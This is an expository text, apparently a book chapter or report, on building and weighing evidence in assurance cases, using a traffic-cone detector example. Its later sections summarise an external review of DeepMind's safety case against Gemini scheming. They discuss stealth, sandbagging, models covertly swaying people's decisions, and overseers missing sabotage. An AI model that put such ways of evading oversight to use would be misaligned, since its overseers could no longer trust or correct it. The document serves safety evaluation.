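A failed run has to stay in the record, because a count of passes means little without the failures. It should stay even if the fault was in the test. For example, if a sprinkler jams and floods the track, the team can mark the run as invalid and give the reason. A reviewer can then judge whether the team invalidates runs only when the detector does badly.

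SCSC point out that a finished document can't show who reviewed it, when, or what became of their comments. Rejected comments are easier to lose than accepted ones because they leave no change in the text. SCSC suggest keeping these exchanges in a separate argument beside the main one, so that the main one stays readable.

Results for old versions no longer support a claim about the current one, but they are still useful. If version 4.1 often missed toppled cones, the testers of version 4.3 know to test for that. The team has to mark the old entries as superseded. Otherwise somebody may add 2,000 passes by version 4.1 to 1,000 by version 4.3 and report 3,000.

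### Test plans fixed in advance

Keeping every entry helps only if the team created an entry for every test. Reviewers can check this by comparing the record with a test plan written beforehand. If plan 9 lists nine combinations of light and water with 60 approaches each, and the record has results for only eight combinations, the team has to explain the missing one.

The plan should also state, before the test, which data the team may exclude. In entry 18, the detection rate was 78%, which is a failure. If the team looked at the results and excluded 520 frames with strong reflections as "unusable", and the detector had missed the cone in 510 of them, the rate would rise to 96% and the failure would become a pass. The team might sincerely believe that the frames were bad, but if the rule was written before the test, a reviewer could at least see that the team had changed it.

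A language model may refuse a question or give a garbled answer, and the tester can discard the answer, try again or count it as a failure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to one of these responses before the experiment. It also proposes that they disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development, because reruns are so easy that a researcher can try many set-ups and publish only the one that worked. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that developers should fix the criteria for releasing a model before they see the results.

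In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, the researchers fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping conditions in advance. They also limited how often they could modify the system and kept all failed attempts.

The plan's date matters because a team could run the tests, write a plan that matches the results and file both together. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore gives full credit only if a report states whether the developers had published their interpretation rules beforehand or shared them with a credible third party. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, researchers in other fields report that registering plans can make projects longer and more stressful, but they recommend it overall.

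### Drawing on documents that already exist

Much of the information for an entry may already be in a model card (a short standard description of a model's purpose, performance and limits) or a similar card for a dataset. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) presents a tool that gathers evidence from these cards and from cards that describe the intended use. Each new experiment gets its own log file, and the team can later copy the results into the cards.

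Sabuncuoglu and colleagues tried this on FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The claim was that FinBERT works fairly across regions. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 0.88, but Sabuncuoglu and colleagues measured 0.57 on a set of Indian financial news. A tool that only copied the published figure would have recorded 0.88 as supporting evidence.

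The low accuracy of 0.57 is strong evidence against a claim that FinBERT performs equally well on Indian news, but on its own it doesn't show that the model treats regions unfairly. The Indian articles differ from the original test data in vocabulary and currency, and perhaps also in how people labelled them. Three standard measures of fairness between groups showed no significant difference. In one example, the model labelled a report of collapsing car sales in Europe as positive with complete confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" didn't change the label, so the researchers classed the error as a problem of reliability, not fairness.

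The cards also had gaps. The card for the Indian dataset lacked information about how its creators had collected the articles and whom they represented. The standard format for model cards had no field for results by subgroup, so the researchers put those under general performance. A team can copy information from existing documents, but somebody still has to decide which claim each result affects and identify what is missing.

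### Links that software can follow

Once the record has hundreds of entries, nobody can trace every connection by eye. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, translated the GSN standard into an ontology that software can search. Claims, pieces of evidence and defeaters become separate items, with links such as "supported by" and "challenges" between them. An engineer can then ask for:

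- every claim at the bottom of the argument that has no evidence;
- every piece of evidence that the team added more than 180 days ago;
- every claim that a particular defeater challenges.

OntoGSN also has rules that mark a claim as invalid if any assumption it relies on turns out to be invalid. The rules rightly don't mark a claim as valid just because its assumptions are valid, since a detector can fail even when its lens is clean.

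The software can't check whether a statement is true or makes sense. It might have caught the drone card's mismatch between C3.2 and G1.2 if one of them didn't exist in the argument, but it would not have detected that a camera limit does nothing about radar clutter. Some searches also depend on wording. The example query for defeaters about jailbreaks searches the text for that word, which means a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. On the cone project, a search for "wet road" would miss an entry about "rain-soaked asphalt", so the team should use fixed terms for conditions and keep free text for explanations.

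### How much to fill in

If each of the 3,000 scenarios had its own entry and each entry took ten minutes, filling them in would take the team 500 hours. Most people would start copying and pasting long before the end. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand has rarely been widely adopted. In their collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce them, and the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. They fill in their cards automatically from existing databases wherever possible, and accept incomplete cards.

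The cone team can avoid most of the work by writing one entry for each batch of tests and keeping the individual results in a log. Failures need more detail, but several can share an entry. Of the 14 failures on the original night drives, the 12 in rain can go into one entry. The other two need their own entries because nobody has established what caused them.

Software can record the version, settings, time and raw results as the test runs, so people should spend their time on the link to the claim, the likely flaws and the review. If time is short, they can add the severity rating and tags next month. They should record the weather on the track and the camera settings right away, because after a few weeks there may be no way to find them out.

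An unanswered field should contain "unknown" rather than be left blank, so that a reader can tell an open question from one nobody asked. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues warn that too much information is also a risk. A reviewer with 3,000 carefully completed forms may well overlook the one about wet nights, and a team that wants to look thorough can fill the record with trivial defeaters it has already answered.

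## How evidence for and against is weighed

The track test alone settled the question of wet nights, because no number of passes on dry roads could make up for 13 failures in 20. Most entries in a record are less decisive, so someone has to judge how much each should count. For example, the detector might pass 500 approaches and then fail one, or the team might answer three of a reviewer's five doubts.

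### How far a result should change a belief

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge evidence using confirmation measures, which measure how much the evidence changes the assessor's belief in a claim. They argue that the obvious measure of confidence, the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, can be high even if the evidence added nothing, because the assessor may already have been confident.

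One such measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of the claim before and after the evidence. Another comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, and it uses this ratio:

> likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1. Good's measure is the logarithm of the ratio, so it is positive for supporting evidence and negative for counter-evidence.

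The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the claim. To get the probability, the assessor multiplies the odds before the evidence by the ratio and converts the result. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also flags 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a ratio of 10. If 1% of the population has the disease, a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. People who answer this question put the probability at 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that they are describing the strength of the evidence instead. Anyone who writes "strong evidence" in a record should therefore make clear whether they mean a high ratio or a high probability.

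Asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were *false* is useful even without numbers. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned damaged. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts did not show that the fuselage needed armour more, because the engines would also have few holes if planes hit there usually crashed and so were never counted. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. A team testing a cone detector would make the same mistake if it judged the detector by the cones in the car's own log, since the log omits every cone that the detector never reported.

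Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people who dislike estimating probabilities use words with representative values, such as "neutral" (0.5), "confident" (0.9) and "very confident" (0.99). If evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, Keynes's measure gives 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". It gives only 0.04 for a move from confident to very confident. Good's measure gives 0.95 and 1.04, ranking the second move higher. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the measures can rank evidence differently, but they expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. They also advise against using a numerical score as a rigid criterion for accepting evidence.

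### Five hundred passes and one failure

Suppose the cone team wants to know whether its detector fails on one approach in a thousand, as the car's safety case requires, or on one in a hundred. It runs 500 independent and representative approaches, and the detector passes them all. A detector with a failure rate of 0.001 would do this about 61% of the time, and a detector with a rate of 0.01 only about 0.7% of the time. The ratio is:

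> (0.999 ÷ 0.99)^500 ≈ 92

If the detector then fails on one more approach, the ratio falls to a tenth of its value, about 9, because a failure is ten times less likely at a rate of 0.001 than at 0.01. Each pass multiplies the ratio by only about 1.009, because a detector with either failure rate passes nearly every time. The team therefore needs about 254 more passes to cancel the failure.

The number of passes that one failure cancels depends only on the claimed failure rate and the alternative rate, so it is not always 254. In the table, the claimed rate is always 0.001, and only the alternative changes.

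| Alternative failure rate | Ratio after 500 passes | One failure multiplies it by | Passes that one failure cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.65 | 0.5 | about 692 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 0.1 | about 254 |
| 0.1 | about 5 × 10²² | 0.01 | about 44 |

A developer who wanted an impressive number could choose the last row. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would show only that the detector isn't very bad. In the first row, the same 500 passes barely favour the claim. This agrees with the rule of thumb for passes without failures, which gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.006, on the failure rate. That bound excludes a rate of 0.01 but not 0.002.

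In practice, the claim is that the rate is *at most* 0.001, so the alternative includes every higher rate, and the team has to decide how plausible each one is. If the team thinks a detector that fails the requirement is equally likely to have a rate of 0.002 or 0.01, the ratio after 500 passes falls from 92 to about 3.2. It falls because 500 passes are only somewhat less likely at a rate of 0.002 than at 0.001.

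The conclusion also depends on the prior odds. If the only possible rates are 0.001 and 0.01 and the team considered them equally likely, a ratio of 92 makes the lower rate 99% probable. If the team had given the lower rate a 1% chance, the same 500 passes would raise it to 48%. Two reviewers who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about the detector. They can find out why more easily if the record includes the rates they compared and their prior odds.

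### Pieces of evidence that overlap

Assessors can multiply the ratios of separate results only if the results are independent, given whether the claim is true. Suppose one engineer reports on the 500 passes and a colleague reports on the same recordings using another measure of detection. Multiplying 92 by 92 would give a ratio of about 8,500, even though nobody has tested the detector on any more cones. The assessor should count only what the second report adds to the first, so if it just repeats the result, its ratio is 1.

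Correlation within one test has the same effect. If the 500 approaches amount to only five independent drives, the ratio is about 1.05.

Assessors can also double-count counter-evidence. Suppose 12 failures all happened on one night because somebody had set the headlights wrongly. An assessor who multiplied the ratio by 0.1 for each failure would conclude that the detector was hopeless, even though the team had found only one problem, the headlight setting.

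In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) say that methods for combining evidence often assume the evidence is independent when it isn't, for example because several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. They call opinions independent only if the sources of evidence behind them don't overlap. By that standard, the two reports on the same 500 recordings are dependent even if the engineers never spoke to each other.

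Dependence also affects what the team should test next. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most if it would be surprising given only the first piece, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. After 500 passes, another 100 on the same kind of approach would not be surprising, so they would add little. Their example of more diverse evidence is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. For a learned detector, the cone team could ask another group to film a different make of cone in a different region. If the detector relies on some peculiarity of the original cones, this test has a good chance of revealing the problem, which the original test could not do.

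Engineers can model more complicated overlaps with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. A network for the cone tests might have one node for correct labels, with arrows to every result that uses those labels. If the labels are wrong, all those results become weaker evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend experimenting with such networks to understand the interactions, then using simpler rules for the actual judgements. The team could at least learn from the experiments which shared assumption to check first.

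### Counting resolved doubts

Baconian probability is the number of resolved doubts out of all listed doubts. Despite its name, it doesn't involve probabilities. A team that has resolved three of five doubts writes 3|5. The lens washer's argument stood at 2|3, with only the doubt about dried insects unresolved.

The score 3|5 is written with a bar because it is a count of doubts, three of five resolved, and not a fraction. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 60% chance of being true, since one of the two open doubts may be enough to make the claim false.

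A team can also easily raise the score without improving the case. Suppose the two open doubts are that the detector misses cones whose tops are hidden and that it fails under dark bridges. The team adds 15 easy doubts, such as whether the camera was plugged in and whether the test files have the right dates, and resolves them all. The score is now 18|20, up from 60% to 90%, but the detector is no better with hidden tops or under bridges. Splitting one resolved doubt into ten smaller ones has the same effect.

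The score also falls when a reviewer finds a serious new problem, going from 3|5 to 3|6. The case looks weaker, although the team understands the detector better than before. Managers who reward high scores therefore give reviewers a reason not to look for problems.

The count is more useful for tracking progress when the list stays the same. If the team agrees on the list before it starts answering, a change from 3|5 to 4|5 does mean that somebody has resolved a doubt. Additions can go on a second list, so that finding a problem doesn't look like lost progress. In either case, the team should name the open doubts next to the score, because a decision-maker needs to know about doubts such as the dark bridges more than the score itself.

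### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability doesn't distinguish between mixed evidence and no evidence. An assessor might put the chance that the detector reports the next cone at 50% because it has found 500 cones out of 1,000, or because nobody has tested it. Subjective logic keeps these situations apart by splitting an opinion into three parts that add up to 1:

> belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
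>
> disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
>
> uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

Here *r* is the number of results for a statement and *s* is the number against it. *W* is a prior weight that determines how quickly results reduce uncertainty. For yes-or-no statements, *W* is usually 2.

Herd and Heinemann apply these formulas to their cone detector, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The denominator is 2,334 + 106 + 2 = 2,442, so belief is 2,334/2,442, disbelief is 106/2,442 and uncertainty is 2/2,442. The table compares the result with two of the conditions for the invented detector, assuming 100 test cones in low sun.

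| Situation | For (*r*) | Against (*s*) | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd and Heinemann's detector | 2,334 | 106 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Cones against low sun | 40 | 60 | 0.392 | 0.588 | 0.020 |
| Cones under dark bridges, untested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the uncertainty separates a known failure from a missing test.

The choice of *W* matters most when there is little data. After three passes and no failures, raising *W* from 2 to 20 increases the uncertainty from 0.40 to 0.87. With 2,440 cones, the same change increases it only from 0.001 to 0.008.

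The belief of 0.956 describes how often the detector finds a cone, not how confident we can be that it meets a required detection rate. If the required rate were 99%, the belief would still be 0.956, even though a detector that misses 106 of 2,440 cones almost certainly doesn't meet that requirement.

The same counts can answer the question about the requirement, with an extra step. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible detection rate is. If every rate was equally plausible before the test and the cones count as independent, the probability that the true rate meets the requirement is:

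- more than 99.9% for a requirement of 94%;
- about 93% for a requirement of 95%;
- about 18% for a requirement of 96%.

Herd and Heinemann attach the opinion of 0.956 to a claim about the model's performance. A reader could easily take it to mean that the claim is 95.6% likely to be true, so the team should write "share of cones detected" beside the figure and report the probability of meeting the requirement separately. (Herd and Heinemann also have a rule for updating such opinions while the car is in use.)

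Subjective logic has different operators for combining independent and overlapping evidence. Cumulative fusion, for independent sources, adds up their counts. If an assessor used it on two reports about the same 2,440 cones, it would treat them as 4,880 cones and halve the uncertainty. Averaging fusion, for dependent sources, would leave this opinion unchanged, but the assessor must first recognize that both reports cover the same cones.

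### From separate results to the top claim

Herd and colleagues extend subjective logic to a whole argument. Every claim, every piece of evidence and every step between them gets an opinion. For each step, an assessor judges how far the conclusion would hold if the premise were true, and how far it would hold if the premise were false. Software then calculates the opinion on the top claim.

In the paper's example, each reasoning step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true. Even with full belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because each step adds uncertainty. The calculation is more useful than a general impression because a reviewer can see that more tests wouldn't raise the 0.86 and that the team would have to justify the steps better.

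With weaker evidence, belief in the top claim falls to 0.74. One of the three pieces of evidence has a disbelief of 0.30, but disbelief in the top claim is only 0.05 because that evidence concerns one of two alternative protective measures, either of which would be enough. The 0.05 is reasonable only if the two measures don't fail together. If both depended on the same fuse, it would be much too low.

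Barrett and colleagues tried two simpler calculations on a small, seven-component part of the draft case about a model's cyber risk. The product method multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each component and assumes nothing about dependence. With either method, each component needed 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. If each component had 90%, overall confidence would be 48% by the product method and 30% by the sum-of-doubts method.

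Some of these components involve judgements about future events, such as how attackers will behave. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to justify for these components, and they expect a complete safety case to be even harder.

To estimate the probabilities, they propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, consider each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Here, language models replace the experts. Other people can then repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a human panel. But the estimates can still be wrong, even if repeating the procedure gives the same results. Models trained on much of the same text may also share the same mistakes, so agreement among five models may be much weaker evidence than five independent estimates.

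The rough numbers are more useful for deciding which doubt to address first. Suppose six of the seven components have 99.3% confidence and one has 80%. The product is about 77%. Raising all six strong components to 100% would increase the product only to 80%, while raising the weak one to 99% would increase it to about 95%. The weak component would still come first if its confidence were really 70% or 85%.

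Effort and likelihood can change that order, and Barrett and colleagues include both in their ranking. Suppose the cone team has two open doubts, one about labels in rain that would take a month to check and one about a shared fuse that would take an hour. The fuse is probably fine, but checking it first makes sense because a fuse fault would disable both the detector and its guard.

### Sub-claims that depend on each other

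Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that both methods lower confidence at every level of the argument, almost regardless of its content. Adding a second, independent line of support for a claim could therefore leave a team less confident in it.

As recently as 2024, they had considered it reasonable to expect any good estimate to lie between the two results. Their new method has no such limits. Instead, the assessor asks *why* a claim has several sub-claims and chooses the calculation accordingly. Suppose an assessor has 90% confidence in each of two sub-claims:

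| How the sub-claims support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Both must be true, dependence unknown | at least 80% |
| Both must be true, independent | 81% |
| Either is enough, dependence unknown | at least 90% |
| Either is enough, independent | 99% |

Every row uses the same two figures of 90%, but the remaining doubt ranges from 20% to 1%. "The detector works in dry daylight" and "the detector works in light rain" belong in the first two rows because the claim covers both conditions. Two separate ways of showing that the car stops before a cone might belong in the last two. Before using the 99%, the team would need evidence that no single cause, such as a wet road or a dirty lens, can defeat both.

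### How practitioners gain confidence

Engineers who write and review assurance cases mostly do without these calculations. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, covers a study based on interviews with 19 practitioners. The most common methods were review by peers or other people, the search for defeaters, and comparison with checklists. The participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Barriers to formal methods of assessing confidence included:

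- the additional work;
- inadequate guidance on how to apply the methods;
- subjective judgements and results that are hard to interpret;
- doubt about whether the methods themselves are trustworthy.

The interviews covered only 19 people and show what practitioners do and prefer, but not whether it works. A checklist can omit dark bridges as easily as a probability model can. Still, the objections are specific enough to be useful. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that few practitioners use quantitative methods, and they hope to automate more of the work. Better software could reduce that work, but it wouldn't address doubts about whether the results mean anything.

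In Diemert's own method, Certus, assessors describe their belief in words, such as "very high belief", and the software represents each phrase as a range with gradual edges instead of an exact probability. Assessors therefore don't have to decide whether their confidence is 0.93 or 0.94. Diemert tested the method through a series of analyses and a case study. These show how it behaves when its inputs or the size of the argument change, but not whether "very high belief" turns out to be justified more often than "high belief".

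### The dispute over quantified confidence

Describing likelihood in words has also caused serious misunderstandings. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs, the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The decision-makers understood a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. If the assessment had included a number, they could at least have disagreed with it openly. A number also lets a team compare two versions of an argument, or trace a low result back to the evidence that caused it. Aviation, industrial and automotive standards already require more rigour for parts whose failure is more dangerous, and Bloomfield and Rushby want a rational way to decide where less evidence is enough.

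But they also cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold. Management relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, which made it easier to dismiss a specific, well-founded doubt.

The main test of methods for quantifying confidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. They examined 12 proposals from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used subjective logic or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Proposers had usually supported their technique with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical assessment.

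Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each example, to check that they understood the technique, and succeeded for ten. They then looked for variations that would produce an implausible result. Where possible, they kept the original structure and weights, so that nobody could blame the result on a misuse of the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12. (Bloomfield and Rushby have since written that all 12 failed, which overstates the result.)

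Such a technique can go wrong. In one proposal, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof about the software. With equal weights, an assessor who was certain of the specification but had no confidence in the proof would still end up moderately confident that the computation was correct.

A counterexample shows that a technique can't be trusted in every case, but not that it is worse than the alternatives, since expert reviewers also make mistakes. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed technique might still do better on average, but they say its proponents must show this with controlled experiments or historical studies. Until that evidence exists, they don't want decisions about critical systems to rely on the technique.

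Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the older techniques failed because they tried to check whether the argument was sound and measure confidence in it at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and deal with the defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect their new method. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the confidence estimates are accurate. To show that, somebody would need to compare many estimates with what later happened to the systems.

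Some confidence figures are much better founded than others. If 3,000 test passes are independent and representative, they support a failure rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, and a reviewer can investigate both assumptions. The same passes support a weaker claim, a failure rate of at most 0.0015, with 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting such figures inside the claim when a decision requires an explicit number. An expert's 90% confidence that a list of hazards is complete has no comparable basis, but it can still help a team find the weakest part of its argument, as long as changing the 90% to 80% doesn't change the conclusion.

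Using the combined figure to decide whether a case passes is much riskier. Suppose a manager will approve any case with at least 95% confidence, and confidence in each of the team's seven components is 98.5%. The product is 90%, so the case fails. If the assessors reconsider and raise each figure to 99.3% without running another test, the case passes, and no reviewer could prove that 99.3% was too high.

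## Keeping the record balanced

The assessors who raised every figure to 99.3% may have sincerely believed each new number. A record can become badly one-sided without anyone lying, because the people who decide which tests to run, which results to double-check and which doubts to write down usually hope for a particular answer.

### How a record tilts

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember whatever fits one's existing beliefs. The cone team has spent years on its detector and expects it to work, so its members are more likely to think of testing it on another make of cone than on a cone under a dark bridge.

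SCSC also describe disconfirmation bias, in which people examine unwelcome evidence critically and accept welcome evidence without checking it. This can distort a record even if every correction is right. Suppose the detector fails on 20 of 1,000 approaches. Because of wrong labels, five of those failures are recorded as passes and five passes as failures, so the raw count is still 20. The team rechecks the 20 recorded failures, finds the five that were mislabelled and removes them. The record now shows 15 failures, a quarter too few, because nobody rechecked the passes. If rechecking the 980 recorded passes would take too much work, the team would do better here to keep the raw count.

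The longer people have worked on a case, the harder it can be to accept news that contradicts it. In SCSC's example, a rising number of failures in service casts doubt on an earlier calculation, but the case's authors dismiss the failures without proper consideration.

Commercial incentives also discourage teams from finding failures. If the team finds a failure a week before launch, the company loses money at once, whereas the consequences of a missed failure come later and may fall on a road crew. SCSC hope to reduce unconscious bias through education and better processes, but education won't remove the pressure to launch on time.

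In the review of the Nimrod loss, Charles Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about safety cases in general, writing that they tend to give "the answer that the customer or designer wants" (quoted by SCSC). Haddon-Cave also warned users of notations such as GSN against assuming that the aircraft is safe and then looking for support, instead of analysing the risk. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, goes further and says that certification should attempt to show that a system is *unsafe*.

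SCSC share the worry but object that searching only for bad news would replace one bias with another. They partly blame the usual definitions, under which a case must convincingly show that the system is safe. They propose instead a case, "without bias", about both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system. Under that definition, an assurance case that shows the system isn't safe yet has succeeded. If a manager treats such a case as a failed document, its writers will learn to conclude that the system is safe.

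### What balance means

A record is balanced if the people keeping it look equally hard for evidence on each side and apply the same standards before accepting it. The two sides don't need the same number of entries. If a detector works on 999 approaches in 1,000, an accurate record has 999 passes for every failure, and evening up the numbers would mislead the reader.

SCSC want authors to seek evidence for and against trust "with equal vigour". Hours alone are a poor measure of this, because a team could spend 500 hours looking for failures on dry roads at noon. The team has to search in conditions where failures are plausible.

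Before accepting or rejecting a result, the team can check that its standards are equal by asking what it would have done if the same test had given the opposite result. The engineers rechecked the failures on wet nights before accepting them. If they would have recorded a pass on a wet night without rechecking it, their standards were unequal.

An assurance case can apply the same standard to accepting evidence for and against trust, yet require stronger evidence for some actions than for others. Lifting a restriction on the car should take stronger evidence than imposing one, because wrongly lifting a restriction could kill someone, while wrongly imposing one would cause some inconvenience.

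Leveson's approach can also be part of a balanced process. Courts don't expect the prosecutor to be neutral, a comparison SCSC also make. SCSC accept either one document or two, as long as the person responsible for the system considers both sides. Since a developer has plenty of reasons to look for supporting evidence, a reviewer who looks only for faults may make the process more balanced.

### A contractual duty to look

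The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, Part 1, Issue 8, 2023) requires contractors to carry out engineering activities that are "capable of detecting counter-evidence". Their safety management plan must name the most effective methods for showing that the system meets its requirements, or for providing counter-evidence. Readers should be able to find both the supporting evidence and the counter-evidence from the safety case report.

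It is better to judge testing by whether it is capable of revealing a failure than by how many hours it lasts. Three thousand approaches at midday can't reveal a failure that occurs only on wet nights, however carefully the team runs them.

According to the standard's notes, counter-evidence can come from incidents, accidents, engineering work or changes in the operating environment. An accident in service may also be evidence against the engineering process that should have caught the problem. The notes include a warning that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. Contractors have to analyse each surprise and decide whether it is part of the design or unsafe. A hopeful team could easily get this wrong, for example by recording "cautious behaviour, as intended" when the car brakes hard behind a truck carrying stacked cones.

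Issue 8 changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. The ministry can still remove requirements that don't apply to a particular contract. The clauses on counter-evidence don't specify how much searching for it is enough.

The standard also keeps the kind of definition that SCSC criticise. It describes a safety case as a structured argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". A contractor therefore has to look for counter-evidence and then write a document that, by definition, concludes that the system is safe.

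### Six outsiders and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six external reviewers examined that argument using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Following Leveson, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

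Their contact with DeepMind was limited. The company clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review doesn't include a reply from DeepMind.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness (usable knowledge of its own circumstances), so showing that it lacks either one is enough. The reviewers disagree and want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. The model's instructions or tools might supply the information it would otherwise have to work out, and the whole case would then depend on its lack of stealth.

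The main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, was also unclear. It does not mention scheming, and the safety case never defines "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

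The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy Gemini or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standards for a deployment decision. Some of their criticisms depend on that choice, since a missing hazard log is a serious gap in a deployment case but normal in a research paper. The reviewers do say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

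The outside reviewers listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, mostly about whether the tests were good enough and whether people would oversee an AI as well as they oversee each other. Most of the ten new ones challenge the argument's structure and premises, such as the wording of the main claim, the need for both abilities, and the decision to test the model without the tools and memory it would have in use.

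### Two expensive accidents

One of those premises is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change, even though nobody had hidden anything.

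The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as worded. Knight Capital is weaker evidence, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. If DeepMind had offered an example that fell that far short of DeepMind's own definition, the reviewers would surely have objected.

It is harder to tell how much accidents show about sabotage. If an honest mistake can get through review, a deliberate one that looks the same can too. But engineers make very many mistakes, and reviewers may catch nearly all of them, so a saboteur with only a few attempts might still need to be unusually good at hiding flaws. A model that writes a large share of a company's code, however, gets far more attempts than that.

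### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the main claim of an assurance case is false or unjustified. It does more than a list of defeaters because its author has to show how the objections fit together. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, and in each they argued that DeepMind's conclusion was unjustified, not that Gemini will cause severe harm.

The counter-case about testing is the most detailed. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but had no argument to rule it out.

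Another counter-case is against relying on human oversight. AI systems work faster than people, produce more than people can review, and may all make the same mistake at once because they share weights. The best evidence for this counter-case comes from DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

The remaining counterargument is that testing a product is never enough by itself. Developers also need to control changes between versions, protect the test software from tampering, and have managers who can resist pressure to weaken safety measures. The aviation and nuclear power industries combine testing with these safeguards.

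Some of these objections would defeat almost any safety case for a language model. For example, the reviewers argue that testing a system from the outside can't demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion. They may well be right, but this objection applies equally to careful and careless developers, so it doesn't help distinguish their cases. The objection about the nine similar tests is more useful, because DeepMind could fix the problem by writing more varied tests.

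### Grading the evidence

Two of the reviewers also weighed the test results using the approach behind confirmation measures, asking whether the results would be more likely if each claim were true. They chose from five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
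| Gemini does worse than people on these tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| A model that fails these tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

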